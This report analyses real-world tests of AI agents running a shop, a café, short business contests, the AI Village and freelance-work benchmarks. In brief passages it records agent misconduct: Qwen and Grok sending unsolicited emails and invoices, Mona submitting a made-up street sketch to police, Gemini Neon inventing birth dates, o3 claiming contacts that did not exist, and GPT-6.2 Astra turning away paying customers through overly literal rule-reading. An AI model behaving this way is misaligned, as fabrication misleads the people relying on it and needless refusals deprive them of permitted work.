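By April 2026 Andon Labs considered running a vending machine under ordinary conditions close to solved. Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes the company as saying that vending machines had become "too easy" for frontier models, and the company has also said that humans could hardly do better. Yet the best model in Vending-Bench 2 earns only about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could. The difference is probably that an office fridge has a limited number of customers, so even an excellent manager can't earn much more than a competent one. The newsroom trial used earlier models, so it doesn't refute the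 company's claim. But Andon Labs builds and runs the machines, and its claim would be more convincing after another trial with hostile customers.

### Andon Market: a shop with rent and staff

Andon Labs next tested an agent in a real shop. The company leased 2102 Union Street in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna controlled the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and choice of staff. It watched the shop through security cameras and communicated by email and telephone. Fortune (2026) adds that in each of Andon Labs' operations, a lead agent makes the main decisions, and other agents under it handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers.

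Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. The shop opened on 1 April 2026, according to the news site Pirate Wires.

The early mistakes were mostly administrative. Luna chose a painter based in Afghanistan, apparently because of a location menu on the review site Yelp. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the remaining 999 on the shop floor. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It couldn't reproduce its own logo, a moon with a face, so the versions on the mural and the merchandise all differ slightly.

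The shop sells books, candles, games, prints and branded goods. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the agent's choices included the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI. An SFGate reporter, whom Slashdot quotes, compared the stock to joke Christmas presents and found nobody else in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon.

Buying something could be difficult. Customers pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they want. When the SFGate reporter asked for a can of Olipop soda, Luna first misheard it as "lollipop", and he was not allowed to pay the clerk. According to The Next Web, when two doctors visited in June, Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The doctors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna about failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs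 they had ordered arrived broken.

Accounts differ on how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, such as ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, making deals with artists and changing the rota. It says Luna asks its human "Board" for help when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. The SFGate reporter thought that people still had to approve every decision. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he was almost running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. Even so, he called it a "decent manager" and praised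 its flexibility about time off.

These accounts are compatible if Luna handles most of the paperwork while the staff decide what happens in the shop. Luna's post is weak evidence on its own, because a model may describe its own work inaccurately and the shop has an interest in appearing autonomous.

### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee. Six days before it began hiring, Luna had written a staff handbook that set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal for further lateness. Some of these details come from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises an article in The Decoder.

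Luna then lost track of the handbook. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. At that rate, the third late arrival would have come at about the fourth shift. Luna recorded only six of the 17. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) counts 27 times that Luna answered a late employee with "no worries". The worker had also charged snacks to the company card and left the sales floor without permission. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but took no further action.

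Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Luna had been too lenient and forgetful, although the announcement invited fears of a ruthless machine. It had written down the right rule but failed to look it up, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily summaries in Vending-Bench and never read them. The human prompt also nearly suggested dismissal, since an employer who asks a manager to reread the lateness policy and reconsider a worker usually has that in mind. The case is therefore poor evidence that an agent can manage staff unaided. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs similarly thinks that current agents follow direct instructions but are weak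 at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting without a prompt.

The sources disagree about which model was responsible. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have changed models during the worker's employment, in which case more than one model would be responsible.

### How much has the shop lost?

Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and they were right. LobsterBlog reports that the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 by mid-August, and in September the SFGate reporter put it at about $60,000. He added that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

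The balance may understate the loss. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly all of the drop in the balance up to August. Luna also had to buy stock and decorate the shop, and two full-time workers at an assumed $20 an hour would together cost about $6,900 a month. Either sales covered most of these extra costs, which seems unlikely for an empty shop, or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account.

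A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December 2026, shows the shop's tablet, which lists Claude Fable 5.2 as Luna's model and displays the figure $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop lost about $34,000 in less than three months, after losing about $40,000 in roughly the first five months, and a newer model had not made it profitable.

Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. The publicity is valuable to Andon Labs, and a business that can lose money for months without closing is under less pressure than an ordinary one. But many of the mistakes, such as the lost rota and the forgotten handbook, had nothing to do with whether the shop was a sensible investment.

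### Andon Café in Stockholm

The café opened on 18 April 2026 in Stockholm's Vasastan district, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). An agent called Mona managed it, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a budget of about $21,000. Andon Labs found the premises and told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details for itself. Mona could also ask for new tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

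Mona was good at setting up the business. It arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for handling food and for outdoor seating, designed the menu and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. For the seating permit, Mona sent the police a made-up sketch of the street outside, which it had never seen, and they returned the application for revision. Mona advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed and interviewed applicants by telephone. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes a barista who at first thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April, and who got the job after a 30-minute interview. The baristas made the coffee and served customers, and Mona sent them instructions on Slack.

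Mona was much worse at deciding what to buy. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) recounts from Andon Labs' description that Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". Mona sometimes ordered too much bread, and sometimes ordered it so late that the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

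Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited context window for the ordering mistakes. Losing sight of earlier orders could explain why an agent would buy gloves again when it already had plenty, but not why it bought the eggs or the canned tomatoes, which were mistakes even as first orders. To avoid those, Mona needed to know what equipment the kitchen had and what people put in a fresh sandwich.

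The café drew plenty of curious visitors in its first weeks. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) and Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), published within three days of each other in May, took opposite views of the business. Landymore reported that the café had made $5,700 in sales but had already spent more than $16,000 of its original budget. Andon Labs hoped that much of the spending was a one-off cost of opening.

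The later figures made that explanation less convincing. Under Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café took about $9,000 in sales and spent about $15,000 on supplies, before wages or rent. Some of the supplies, such as the 6,000 napkins, would surely last for months, but the café couldn't use week-old bread. Mona was also easy to deceive.

Andon Labs then replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ordered too little instead of too much. Under-ordering is less visible than a shelf of unwanted gloves but can cost more. Suppose a sandwich costs $2 to make and sells for $8. The café loses $2 on each unsold sandwich and $6 of profit on each customer it turns away. With those numbers, a sensible manager would accept some waste and make enough sandwiches to meet demand on about three days out of four (6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75). To do this, the agent needs to keep a record of daily sales, estimate how much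 they vary, and notice when demand changes, as it did once the initial curiosity had passed.

By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many of those days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. The café had taken about $240 a day in its first three and a half weeks. Ten purchases at $8 each would bring in $80, which would not pay a barista for a full day in most of Europe. The original budget is unlikely to have lasted until November on such sales, so Andon Labs presumably put in more money, whereas an ordinary café would probably have closed.

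### Why did only the vending machine make money?

The simplest difference is rent. Seymour Cash once congratulated Claudius on a day with $408.75 in sales, about twice its target. At the 50 per cent margin Seymour Cash demanded, those sales would leave about $200, which is good for a fridge in the corner of a lunchroom but would not cover Andon Market's rent of about $250 a day.

If Andon Market sold its goods for twice what it pays for them and the average customer spent $25, it would need 20 paying customers a day to cover the rent. To also cover the wages of two full-time workers at $20 an hour, it would need about 38. When *IEEE Spectrum* spoke to the clerk an hour into a shift, two people had come in and neither had bought anything.

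Wages also matter because a shop or café needs someone behind the counter all day, whether or not customers come, while a vending machine needs only occasional visits, which Claudius paid for by the hour. Staff also add to the manager's work because they need rotas, instructions and sometimes discipline. Luna made some of its worst mistakes in these tasks.

Forgetting is more expensive when goods are perishable. If Claudius ordered too many cans of cola, it could sell them the following month. Custom orders carried even less risk after customers began to pay in advance. Mona had to predict each day how much bread the café would need, and ordering too much or too little lost money by that evening.

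Location also favours the office machine. Its customers work in the same building, come past every day and can request products on Slack, so the agent doesn't have to find them. Andon Market and Andon Café have to attract strangers who can easily go elsewhere. Location can't fully explain the shop's results, though. The SFGate reporter thought Union Street a good place for passing trade, but people were walking past the shop, and Luna had chosen the goods it sold.

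Andon Labs chose the premises and signed the leases, so the agents are not responsible for every loss. Many shops and cafés with human managers fail too. A competent human manager would almost certainly have let the clerk sell the soda, but nobody can tell how much of the lost money that person would have saved without a human running the same shop on the same lease.

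## What happens when several models get the same open-ended goal in the real world?

A comparative live test gives several models the same goal, tools and money at the same time. Andon Market and Andon Café each had one AI manager at a time, so it was hard to tell whether poor results came from the manager or the location. If three models open businesses on the same day with the same budget, they at least face the same season and public. The comparison is still loose because each model chooses its own business, and selling funeral programmes is a different job from selling translations.

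### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs published the results of Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) on 5 December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on Andon Labs' Pion platform. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a Stripe account for taking payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agent running each business could start other agents to share the work. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. Andon Labs ranked the models by the average profit of their five businesses.

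The agents had to follow four rules:

- no unsolicited messages to potential customers
- easy refunds
- delivery within 24 hours
- a product that customers could not get by simply asking a chatbot

The chatbot rule excludes text on request, the easiest product for a language model to offer. Because unsolicited messages, the cheapest way to find customers, are also banned, an agent with a new website had to buy advertising or hope that someone would find the site.

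All 15 businesses lost money. The table uses the results that Andon Labs lists for each business and the revenue that Faisal reports. Total spending is revenue plus losses.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest loss | $18 (Exhibit Volume) | $95 (Tacky & Bright) | $130 (Pine & Crew) |
| Second smallest | $30 (Shack Atlas) | $104 (Translated by Tomorrow) | $265 (ClearLoad) |
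| Middle | $64 (Nolan Drawing Office) | $134 (Rescheck Desk) | $273 (Hearthwish) |
| Second largest | $81 (Jolly Take) | $177 (Santa Picked Up) | $303 (Giltpost) |
| Largest loss | $254 (Gathered Portrait) | $503 (Same Day Funeral Programs) | $311 (DayRun Print) |
| Average loss | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Total spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |

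The model in first place sold nothing. Together, the three models spent less than a quarter of the $15,000 available, so a lack of money did not limit them.

### Where the money went

All 12 sales came through Google Ads, so the results depended mostly on what the agents paid to bring in visitors and how many of those visitors bought something. Faisal reports that 1.7 per cent of clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people.

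Eleven sales at a conversion rate of 1.7 per cent imply roughly 650 clicks. If 4 per cent of those visitors had bought something at the same average price of $63, Fable would have made about $1,640 in sales. Its five businesses together would then have finished within $70 of breaking even, before the cost of filling the extra orders. So the low conversion rate accounts for nearly all of Fable's loss. The model may not be the only cause of the low rate, since a shop with no reviews or history would probably put off some customers whoever ran it.

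Two of Fable's businesses brought in most of its revenue. Rescheck Desk, which sold energy-code permit reports to builders, took in $316 from four sales after spending about $450. The funeral business took in $338 from two sales but spent about $841, or about $420 for each $169 order. Selling more on the same terms would have increased the loss.

Neon spent a similar amount of money but made only one sale. At Fable's rate of one sale for every $156 spent, it would have made nine. Such a large gap is hard to explain by bad luck.

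Astra's record is more ambiguous. It spent $65 per business on advertising, or $325 in all, which would have produced about two sales at Fable's rate. A seller who expects two sales will get none about one time in eight, so Astra's lack of sales is only weak evidence that its offers were less attractive. But Astra also turned away people who were ready to pay, because it read the 24-hour delivery rule very literally. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help.

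Faisal says the contest allowed no human help, but some must have been available, because he also notes that Neon completed tasks that the other models sent to a person. Neon's independence also had a drawback, since it made up birth dates for sign-up forms. Many employers would want an agent to ask before it accepts a contract in their name, but in a 77-hour contest, waiting for an answer uses up selling time.

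### Are five businesses per model enough for a ranking?

The results varied a lot even among businesses run by the same model. Without its funeral business, Fable's average loss would fall from $203 to $128. The standard error estimates how much a model's average would typically vary if the model started five new businesses under the same conditions. It is the standard deviation of the five results divided by the square root of five, which gives about $43 for Astra ($95 ÷ 2.24), $76 for Fable and $33 for Neon.

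To compare two models, we combine their standard errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

| Comparison | Gap in average loss | Combined standard error | Gap ÷ error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra and Fable | $113 | $88 | 1.3 |
| Fable and Neon | $54 | $83 | 0.6 |
| Astra and Neon | $167 | $54 | 3.1 |

With samples this small, a gap needs to be about 2.4 times the error to be statistically significant by the usual test. Astra's lead over second-place Fable is far below that, so it could be due to chance. The gap between second and third place could be too, but Astra and Neon probably do differ.

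A check that uses only the order of the results supports the same conclusion. Of the ten losses by Astra and Neon, Astra had the four smallest and the sixth smallest. Only four of the 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five are at least this lopsided, so the probability of such a split would be 1.6 per cent if the choice of model made no difference. The evidence is a little weaker than this figure suggests, because comparing three pairs of models gives three chances of a fluke. The contest also took place in the weeks before Christmas, and the models might finish in a different order in February.

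Even Astra's lead over Neon came from lower spending and had little to do with success in business. Neon sold more than Astra, but it spent $282 per business, while Astra spent $89.

### Doing nothing would have won

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have broken even, ahead of all 15 businesses. Andon Labs acknowledges this, and Faisal quotes its explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". But Astra still bought advertisements.

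Refusing a bad bet is part of business sense. An investor who gave each model $1,000 would rather get back Astra's average of $911 than Neon's $744. The ranking therefore fairly shows which model lost the least money in three days, but it is a poor measure of which is closest to building a profitable business, because an agent that correctly refused a bad bet gets the same score as one that could not get anything started.

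A daily fee like the one in Vending-Bench 2 would make idleness unprofitable, but every business would pay it, so the idle one would still come first. A longer run would help more. A new business pays for its website and first advertisements at the start but gets repeat customers and recommendations later, so even a good business may show a loss after 77 hours.

Andon Labs could also rank the models by revenue per dollar spent. Fable earned 41 cents for each dollar, Neon 9 cents and Astra nothing, which is closer to how well they sold. An agent could exploit this score too, by spending $5, making one lucky sale and stopping. Requiring a minimum number of delivered orders that customers did not return would prevent this. A good score would also count the hours of human help, since an agent that needs a person for every sign-up form saves its owner less work.

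The published losses leave out the cost of running the models. In Bottleneck Labs' similar test, model usage cost about $400 per agent for 72 hours. At that rate, MMM-Bench's 15 businesses would have cost more than $6,000 to run, over twice their combined loss of $2,742. This is only a rough estimate because the two tests used different models and harnesses.

Andon Labs concludes that frontier models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The results clearly support the first claim. Fable's figures give some support to the second, since revenue at an ordinary conversion rate would nearly have covered its spending on the businesses. The shortfall would be much larger if it included the cost of running Fable itself.

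### Seven models with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs ran its test in the summer of 2026 with older models. Each of the seven agents got a Mac mini that it could use without restrictions, a bank account with $300, a Stripe account and an email address. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

The agents made 27,053 tool calls in 72 hours and found no customers. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents' combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740, an average loss of about $51 each, which is less than Astra lost in MMM-Bench. Here, too, an agent that did nothing would have done better. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the run, and the one running on the model Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight.

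The agents that did work relied mainly on email. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours and got no response to its first 20 messages. Qwen 3.8 built a service that audits code and persuaded one developer to recommend it publicly in return for a free audit. Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen and Grok runs after both agents sent unwanted emails and invoices.

The seven websites together had only 11 genuine visitors, too few to make a sale likely even if 4 per cent of visitors bought something. The agents' advertisements appeared only 76 times, whereas Fable's alone drew hundreds of clicks. MMM-Bench's ban on unsolicited messages may therefore have helped its agents by pushing them towards advertising. But they also ran on newer models and had more than three times as much money, so comparing the two tests cannot show how much the ban mattered.

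### The AI Village

The AI Village tests a wider range of goals, and its agents work together. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes its first nine months, when 19 frontier models pursued 16 goals. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, and a Google account with email and documents, and the agents share a group chat. Staff at Sage set a new goal every one to four weeks and retire models that cannot use the tools or that keep disrupting the others.

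The agents at first worked two hours each weekday, and later four. Human staff mostly leave them alone. According to the project's blog, AI Village, staff usually send one message to start a goal and perhaps one to four more each week. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the cost as about $50,000 a year.

Some goals had results that are easy to measure. The running times come from AI Digest, the website that hosts the Village. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the site's summaries of the goals, which carry a warning that they may contain mistakes.

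| Goal and starting month | Running time | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise money for charity (April 2025) | 66 hours | $1,984 raised |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people (May) | 48 hours | 23 people came |
| Run competing merchandise stores (June) | 31 hours | About $200 in total; the best store made $126 profit |
| Run an experiment on human subjects (September) | 36 hours | 39 of the 126 responses needed |
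| Reduce global poverty (October) | 46 hours | A website for checking eligibility for benefits; no replies from more than 50 charities |

In a later goal, the agents wrote newsletters on the publishing site Substack, and the most popular one gained 98 subscribers in a week.

These results are real, but the agents had a friendly audience. Viewers of the Village were often the agents' customers and readers, and during the fundraiser and the event they could also give advice in the chat. Short descriptions also make the outcomes look better than they were. The agents recruited 39 strangers for their experiment, which takes some skill, but they had never set up the different conditions it was supposed to compare, so its data could not have answered their question even with all 126 responses.

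The agents lost many hours to trouble with ordinary software. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in its store because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these misclicks in its memory as system faults, so when it misclicked again, it assumed the software had failed. In a later week the agents neglected a debate tournament to document supposed bugs, and they could not reproduce 48 per cent of them.

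The group chat let mistakes spread. While planning the event, OpenAI's o3 posted that it had a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. The other agents accepted this and lost more than eight hours. At other times, sharing information helped. When the agents competed to complete as many online games as possible, they copied one another's choices of easy games and scored higher than they would have alone. Tekofsky reports that a single agent given one of the Village's goals is typically about as effective as the whole group. If that holds up, using more agents adds little except cost, at least for goals of this kind.

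### Did newer models do better?

Tekofsky found that the models of late 2025 were much better at staying on task. The earlier o3 repeatedly dropped its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets and made up resources such as a phone and a budget. GPT-5.2, its successor at the end of the year, did neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help, while Gemini 3 Pro kept working after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it made 18 exhibits to Sonnet's 8 when the agents built a digital museum.

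It also played 15 chess matches to Sonnet's 8. This is evidence of speed but not of chess skill, since the only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that used the chess program Stockfish to choose their moves. Newer agents tended to run out of ideas once they had done the most obvious tasks, and they more often assumed that they were in training or a test. For example, Gemini 3 Pro noted the correct date and then added "in this simulation", although the people it dealt with were real.

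In 2026 the Village repeated its charity fundraiser with newer models and a similar number of hours. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, does not think the models had become worse at fundraising. They built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, which was more impressive work than the year before. But most of the 2025 donations had come from people following the project, and fewer followed it this time. Humans could no longer join the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty.

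The agents also chose their audience badly, doing most of their promotion on sites where other AI agents post. On one, a small blogging platform with 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, although the site's readers were unlikely to donate. On Twitter, Sonnet 3.7 had attracted hundreds of followers in 2025, but GPT-5.4 barely reached ten. The public's loss of interest was not the only problem, because the newer agents could produce far more material but posted much of it where it could not help the charity.

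The 2026 fundraiser and MMM-Bench both show that money is a weak measure of ability. The total depends on how many people are willing to pay, which can change more in a year than the models do. Counting exhibits or websites avoids this problem but can reward output that nobody wants. Goals with an outside check on quality, such as whether strangers subscribe or a charity replies, are more informative, as long as the strangers are not already fans of the project.

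Memory also remained a problem in 2026. Gemini 3.1 made a sensible note to avoid some discussion threads where the agents were talking in circles. When it later condensed its notes to save space, it turned this one into a warning that reading the threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". It then kept a long list of forbidden threads. Unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Vending-Bench, Gemini used its notes, but they had become wrong. In a group, other agents may then act on the same error. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes GPT-5.4's observation that an outdated note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later". To cope with this, the agents leave lessons and handover notes for their future selves.

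There is only one copy of each model in the Village, and it carries its memories from one goal to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro's despair might be typical of the model, or it might come from one unlucky week whose record stayed in its notes. Tekofsky therefore urges caution about generalising from the Village. Andon Labs' AI-operated radio stations have the same "N = 1" problem. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents across the company's deployments, including the stations, planned poorly over long periods and were easy to manipulate. Because this finding pools shops, machines and stations, it cannot show which model would run a station best.

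## How often is an agent's work good enough for a client or employer?

A business's profit depends on its location, customers and luck as well as on the agent running it. Evaluators can avoid much of the effect of these other factors by giving an agent a job that a professional has already done and judging only the finished work. This is also closer to how most companies would use an agent, since far more of them want a floor plan or a data chart than want an agent to run a whole shop.

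The Remote Labor Index is a large test built from freelance projects. The best published score on it rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 41.3 per cent in November 2026. But that same November, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

### 240 freelance projects

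For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, 3D modelling, video animation, game development, audio production and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, any input files, and the deliverable, which is the finished work that a professional handed over.

The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers, and advertised for projects in the 43 that suited a test. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had completed an average of 89 jobs on the site. The freelancers supplied 550 pieces of past work and received an average of $41 for each. About 200 of these passed the checks. Most of the remaining projects came from people who had published digital work online and agreed to its use, and the researchers commissioned a few themselves.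 Most of the collection is therefore work that a client once paid for.

These projects are large by the standards of AI testing. The professionals reported a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9, with some projects taking more than 100 hours. The median price was $200 and the mean was $633. In total, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000, or a little over $20 an hour.

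Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result, such as improving a website's search ranking. Agents might well do badly at some of this work, judging by the trouble Luna and Mona had with their staff. The researchers also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. These choices bias the score in opposite directions, so it is not an estimate of the share of all remote work that AI could take over.

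### How the judges decide

Each judge reads the brief, looks at the professional's deliverable and then examines the agent's. The judge chooses one of three verdicts:

- the agent's work is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it
- it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it
- it is acceptable and also better overall than the professional's

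The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which a majority of judges would accept the agent's work. Judges spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each project and stop early if they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. If the professional's version has a small flaw, they must overlook the same flaw in the agent's.

The researchers first tried a rubric, a written list of criteria, for each project. Rubrics did not work well for things like design, where a deliverable could meet every criterion and still look amateurish.

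The judges agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because when agents fail almost everything, judges can agree by rejecting nearly all the work. Two judges who each accepted 2.5 per cent of the work at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951).

The researchers' own checks are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every deliverable the judges had accepted, to catch mistaken passes. Two of them also checked a random sample of 50 projects for mistaken rejections and found none. A sample that small can't rule out a mistaken rejection rate of up to 5.8 per cent, so the best agent's true acceptance rate in 2025 could have been as high as about 8 per cent, which would still have been poor.

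The comparison is harsh on the agents in some ways. It measures them against a professional's work that a client had already accepted, but clients are sometimes disappointed with a new freelancer's work, so a second freelancer would also score below 100 per cent. The agents were also instructed not to ask questions, whereas a freelancer can usually message the client about an unclear brief.

### Why the work failed

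Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations into four types of failure. A deliverable could have more than one.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Drawings made of simple shapes, like a child's |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
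| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance from one 3D view to the next |

The agents were often unable to check and fix their own work, especially when this meant watching a video, playing a game or looking at a building from several angles. A freelancer, for example, would notice that a video was only 8 seconds long before sending it. The agents' few successes were mostly in work that depends on text, code, images or sound, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the music, designing logos and building interactive charts.

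The agents also tended to succeed on cheaper projects. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded on six projects worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each. These made up 2.5 per cent of the projects but only 1.2 per cent of the available money.

Nearly every agent failed nearly every project, so the researchers also had judges compare pairs of agents and decide which had come closer to succeeding. They converted these judgements into Elo scores, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being judged better, and set the professionals' score at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, and newer models generally did better than older ones. So agents were improving, even though too few projects succeeded for the automation rate to show it clearly.

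### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

In this table, the number of accepted projects comes from working backwards from the published percentages.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects accepted | Harness and budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 | Manus's own harness; no agent in the test spent more than $30 on a project |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 of 240 | Claude Cowork |
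| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 of 240 | Codex CLI with additions, up to $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 of 240 | Claude Code with additions, up to $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1%, later 15.8% | 35 of 218, later 38 of 240 | Claude Code with additions, up to $150 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | About 99 of 240 | High effort setting |

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran the 2025 test with human judges and also produced the July 2026 results. According to the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, its partners at Scale Labs did the human grading.

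The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reported a score of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6 per cent. The Center for AI Safety now reports 15.8 per cent, which is consistent with Fable 5 succeeding on three of those 22.

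Anthropic, which sells Fable 5.2, chose to publish the 41.3 per cent score in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark's makers keep 230 of the projects private and invite developers to contact Scale for an evaluation, so they probably had some part in the grading. Anthropic also lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent each. If all three models were tested under the same conditions, these scores are better comparisons for Fable 5.2 than the July scores, and they suggest that it succeeded about twice as often as its nearest rivals.

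This rise is too large to be due to chance. A score of 41.3 per cent might have been about 6 points higher or lower with a different set of 240 similar projects, but Fable 5.2 leads Fable 5 by more than 25 points.

A better harness could explain part of the rise since 2025. In the first test, producing a deliverable cost $2.34 on average, and the computer-use harness stopped after an hour by default. In July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours and a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound. It could also use a powerful graphics processor if needed. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

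The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic, because the first tended to overrate its own work. The critic opened the files, took screenshots, compared everything with the brief and sent the work back for changes until it approved the work or the money ran out. A critic like this would probably catch basic mistakes such as an 8-second video or an empty file, which ruined many deliverables in 2025.

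It is unknown how much of the improvement came from the new harness, because the old models were not retested with it. The 2025 results include one small comparison of harnesses, in which GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent of the projects with a harness based on typed commands and 0.8 per cent with one that let it use a mouse and screen, a difference of only two projects. The July models had nearly the same setup, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 probably reflects a difference between the models, although the larger budget may have helped.

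Even the improved work had flaws. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables and judges that a client would accept none of them as finished work. It also found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, so length alone does not explain these failures.

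### Would a client save money?

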